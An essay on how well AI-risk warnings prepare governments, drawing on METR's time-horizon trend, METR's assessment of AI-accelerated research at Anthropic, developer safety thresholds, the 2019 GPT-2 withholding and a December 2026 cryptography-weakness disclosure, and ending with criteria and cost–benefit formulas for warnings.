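| 98% | 33 minutes | 20 |

The last column assumes that horizons at every success rate double every 3.6 months. METR finds similar trends at 50% and 80%, but it does not publish a 99% horizon. To measure one, it would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost no faulty tasks among them. The bottom row is therefore a guess at the size of the gap.

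How much warning the 50% horizon gives depends on the danger. An employer deciding whether to replace an accountant needs high reliability, so the 50% horizon could arrive a year or two before the change. A hacker can try again after a failure, so for misuse it may give little or no advance notice. Five independent attempts with a 50% success rate give a 97% chance of at least one success, although repetition helps less if a model always fails on some tasks, as GPT-5 did.

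### Running out of hard tasks

The test became least precise when people most wanted its results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over twenty. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The intervals were wide because the test was nearly saturated.

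On 8 May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, METR added an early version of that model to its chart of AI time horizons, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It published results from harder tasks in November. Horizons roughly triple in six months at the current pace, so this was a long time for the chart to be imprecise, and it came while Washington was trying to decide how dangerous the new models were. Harder tasks are slow and expensive to produce because each one takes several experts days of paid work.

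Replacing the tasks also makes old forecasts harder to score, which keeps forecasters from building a clear track record. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted a record horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave a 60% chance that it would be between about 15 and 40 hours. By March, she thought this was much too low. The 27 hours reported in November is close to her original prediction, but she had made that prediction about the older tasks.

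### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's chart shows little about unannounced models or how fast developers are building the next ones. To learn more, METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the staff held about fifteen interviews, examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use, and took no payment.

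METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. The main calculation used Anthropic's version of the ECI and gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowered the factor to 1.4. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. In one year, Anthropic would make about sixteen months of progress at its earlier pace if the figure were 1.3 and three years' worth if it were 3, and a government would plan very differently for those two cases.

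Readers have little chance of narrowing the range themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic thought it could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it, so the public at least knows that evidence is missing. METR also reports that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret much of this evidence, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

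Anthropic's reason is serious, because describing how one company doubled its pace could help its rivals do the same. But it applies most strongly to the best evidence of acceleration, so if developers follow it, outsiders will have the least information when progress is fastest.

Anthropic's published wording was less informative than its private wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public August report said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version added that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded that factor. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR had already judged in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about these risks, partly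 because it relied on a weak staff survey (METR, 2026).

### Thresholds set in advance

A number like 2 matters only if someone has decided beforehand what should happen when a company reaches it. Developers have written such thresholds into their safety policies. Without them, a company could see a result and then decide it was nothing to worry about.

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold is met if the company observes a large enough speed-up or expects one. Anthropic based its announcement on expected progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

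An early-warning threshold should count expected progress, because one that counts only what has already happened leaves no lead time. But nobody can check an expectation the way they can check a test result. Anthropic wrote the threshold, made the forecast and judged whether it had met the condition. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. Having an outside body with access to the same data make the decision would keep the lead time and remove the conflict of interest.

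OpenAI's use of a threshold in September was easier to follow because it led to a specific restriction. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level in cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would initially get access to its strongest cybersecurity abilities. But OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and announcing that a product is dangerously capable can also serve as advertising.

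### A yearly report for governments

Most ministers will never look at METR's chart, but their staff may read a summary of it. The main international summary is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes METR's chart as one of the report's key references.

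Officials who would distrust a developer or a small nonprofit may believe a trend published in a report with this backing, and no government can easily dismiss the report as the work of a rival. But it makes no policy recommendations, so each government must decide what a finding requires and who should act. A yearly report is also slow for this subject, because time horizons that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold between editions. To keep up with this pace, the report added shorter updates between full editions in the autumn of 2025.

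### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI gave one of the first well-known warnings from a developer in February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2. It withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because people might use it to write fake news, spam or messages in someone else's name. It published a small version at once and larger ones in May and August. In August, two researchers released a copy they had built themselves. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

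People often remember this as a false alarm, which is fair for GPT-2 itself, but the dangers OpenAI named did become real with later models. In the announcement, which was more careful than its reputation, OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It also used the nine months to work with outside researchers on how convincing the model's text was and how well software could detect it.

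In 2019, even legislators who took OpenAI's warning seriously had nothing specific to do about it. OpenAI had not said how good a model would have to be before the danger became serious, or roughly when such a model would exist, so no one could tell whether the company was wrong or several years early. When the full model came out and little happened, critics could reasonably conclude that the danger had passed.

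### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Secure websites depend on mathematical problems that are easy to set and, as far as anyone knows, extremely slow to solve. Two common systems are RSA, which probably relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography. A large quantum computer could break both, so the US standards agency, NIST, ran a long public process to choose replacements and published the first in 2024.

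In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that NIST's new standards did not share the weaknesses. Both companies said they would move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

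The biggest difference from GPT-2 is that a remedy already existed. When the warning came, the standards for quantum-resistant encryption had been public for two years and governments had set deadlines for using them. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that an executive order earlier in 2026 had moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, and that new purchases for national security systems must use the new algorithms from 1 January. The National Security Agency (NSA), which sets the rules for those systems, published a list of steps on 2 December, starting with an inventory of the algorithms each organisation uses.

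The public had received a milder notice in July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that its researchers had used Mythos Preview to find improved attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, but readers could infer that AI had become useful for finding such attacks.

### A confused week

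The public received the warning in separate announcements. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind the new standards. Two days later, the NSA called for an immediate speed-up, and eight technology companies supported it. A separate government statement that day said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Otto's article, also published that day, linked the NSA's call to Anthropic's research, but the companies later said the two were unrelated.

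Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote in a post that he had been briefed, and he told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected (quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Tsai, 2026). *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) notes that Prince then retreated to recommending the NSA's guidelines.

Specialists tried to work out the missing details from the advisory's wording. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that a common type of elliptic curve with 256-bit keys was probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought, because the NSA wanted operators to look for it while still allowing RSA and a larger curve for some purposes. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA had already preferred the same alternatives in older guidance and the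 list might have looked the same without any new attack.

If Valsorda is right, leaving out the name of the affected system hid little from a capable attacker, who could make the same inference within hours. If he is wrong, engineers may have spent the week worrying about the wrong algorithm. Withholding the attack methods is much easier to justify than withholding the name, because defenders need the name to know what to replace first.

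Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, also worried that a hurried change to so many systems could cause outages that a planned one would avoid. He criticised NIST for publishing a single short statement that named no algorithms, and reported that people who knew the details were sworn to secrecy.

Bitcoin's price plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies soared. By Saturday the government and the companies were coordinating their statements, and an American official told reporters that people did not need to hoard food (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). Britain's cybersecurity agency came closer to confirming the discovery independently when its chief technical officer said it was new and valid, though he too saw no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

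"Hurry" and "no immediate threat" sound contradictory, but they can both be true. An adversary can record encrypted messages today and read them once an attack becomes practical. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as a simple rule. An organisation is already late if

x + y > z

where x is how long its data must stay secret, y is how long it needs to change systems, and z is how long it will take before someone can break the old one. If secrets must last ten years, the change takes three and an attack is eight years away, some of the messages it sends during the change will become readable too early. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) points out that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, whereas few people care who will read their shopping history in 75 years. The NSA should therefore hurry even if z is large. The first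 announcements did not make this distinction clear to ordinary readers.

### What makes a warning usable

The Internet engineers who planned for larger routing tables in 1992 could connect a growth rate to a specific failure, and it was their job to prevent it. For an AI warning to be as useful, an official has to know what level of ability to watch for and roughly when to expect it. Otherwise, nobody can later check whether the warning was correct. The official also has to know who is responsible for responding and what they should do, so that concern leads to action. Finally, the official has to know how often the same source has been right, which helps in deciding how much to spend on the response.

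| Criterion | METR's trend, November 2026 | GPT-2 notice, 2019 | Anthropic's threshold, 2026 | Cryptography notices, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named threshold | Task length, tied to no particular danger | None | A speed-up in AI progress | Not disclosed |
| Date range | Readers can calculate one | None | Covers expected progress | None for an attack; 2027 to 2030 for much of the remedy |
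| Responsible body | None | OpenAI | Anthropic | NSA and NIST |
| Prepared action | None | Gradual release | Left to the company | Replace old algorithms |
| Record | Public since 2025; too slow so far | None | METR disputed the August wording | Too early to judge |

The cryptography notices led to the most concrete response, and they are the only ones in the table with both a public body and a finished remedy. Most of the confusion arose over their weakest point, the missing threshold. These results fit the criteria, but four cases chosen with hindsight are a weak test. The notices also came from two famous companies and the NSA, so people would have listened anyway.

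A warning can meet most of the criteria and still be wrong. In 1931 the US Department of Agriculture warned of a shortage of colts. The warning had a number, a responsible body and a prepared action, but the department had misjudged the demand for horses. A published record of its earlier forecasts might have made farmers more careful, though even a forecaster with a good record can miss a change as large as the tractor.

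The Mythos announcement prompted far more reaction in Washington than the UK institute's cyber trend did, although the trend was much closer to a forecast. This is awkward for the criteria, but they describe what helps people prepare, and a dramatic announcement can get more attention without meeting them.

Governments could turn METR's trend into a more usable warning. The original study extrapolated the trend to a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, in 2030. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, horizons would reach 167 hours in September 2027 if they doubled every 3.6 months, or in about June 2028 if they doubled every seven months. If the starting level is off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, the range widens to between April 2027 and February 2029. A government could instruct its AI testing centre to prepare for the 167-hour threshold by having staff, secure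 computers and an agreement with each developer ready by April 2027. It could also publish the forecast and score its accuracy afterwards.

The range depends on METR keeping a comparable set of tasks, and METR warns against relying much on time horizons measured in months. None of its tasks require going back and forth with a colleague, as most month-long projects do. The testing centre would therefore have to add tests for the specific danger it cared about.

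### The price of a false alarm

Preparing is worthwhile on average if

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the danger arrives, L is the loss that preparation would prevent and C is its cost. Spending $1 million to prevent a loss of $50 million makes sense whenever the probability is above 2%. At 5%, nineteen out of twenty such warnings would turn out to be false alarms, and acting on all of them would still save more than it cost. A run of false alarms is therefore not enough to show that the warnings were bad, especially if the source gave a low probability each time.

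The formula leaves out the effect of a false alarm on the next warning. If each false alarm made a tenth of the remaining audience stop responding, only 59% would respond after five. That rate is invented and the real one is unknown, but the effect gives people who issue warnings a reason to state a probability and a date. In August 2026 more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). "Months" conveys urgency but sets no date after which a reader could call the warning wrong.

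The harm from a false alarm also depends on the response. Even if the newly discovered weaknesses never lead to a practical attack, organisations will have replaced algorithms they already had to replace because of quantum computers, so the only waste is the extra cost of doing it quickly. Holding back GPT-2 kept the full model from other researchers for nine months. The eighteen-day ban on Mythos's successors disrupted security work in allied countries, and a mistaken halt to a whole line of medical or scientific research could do far more harm. Officials can hire testers and list vulnerable systems based on a rough trend, and reserve expensive or irreversible measures for warnings that an outside body has checked.
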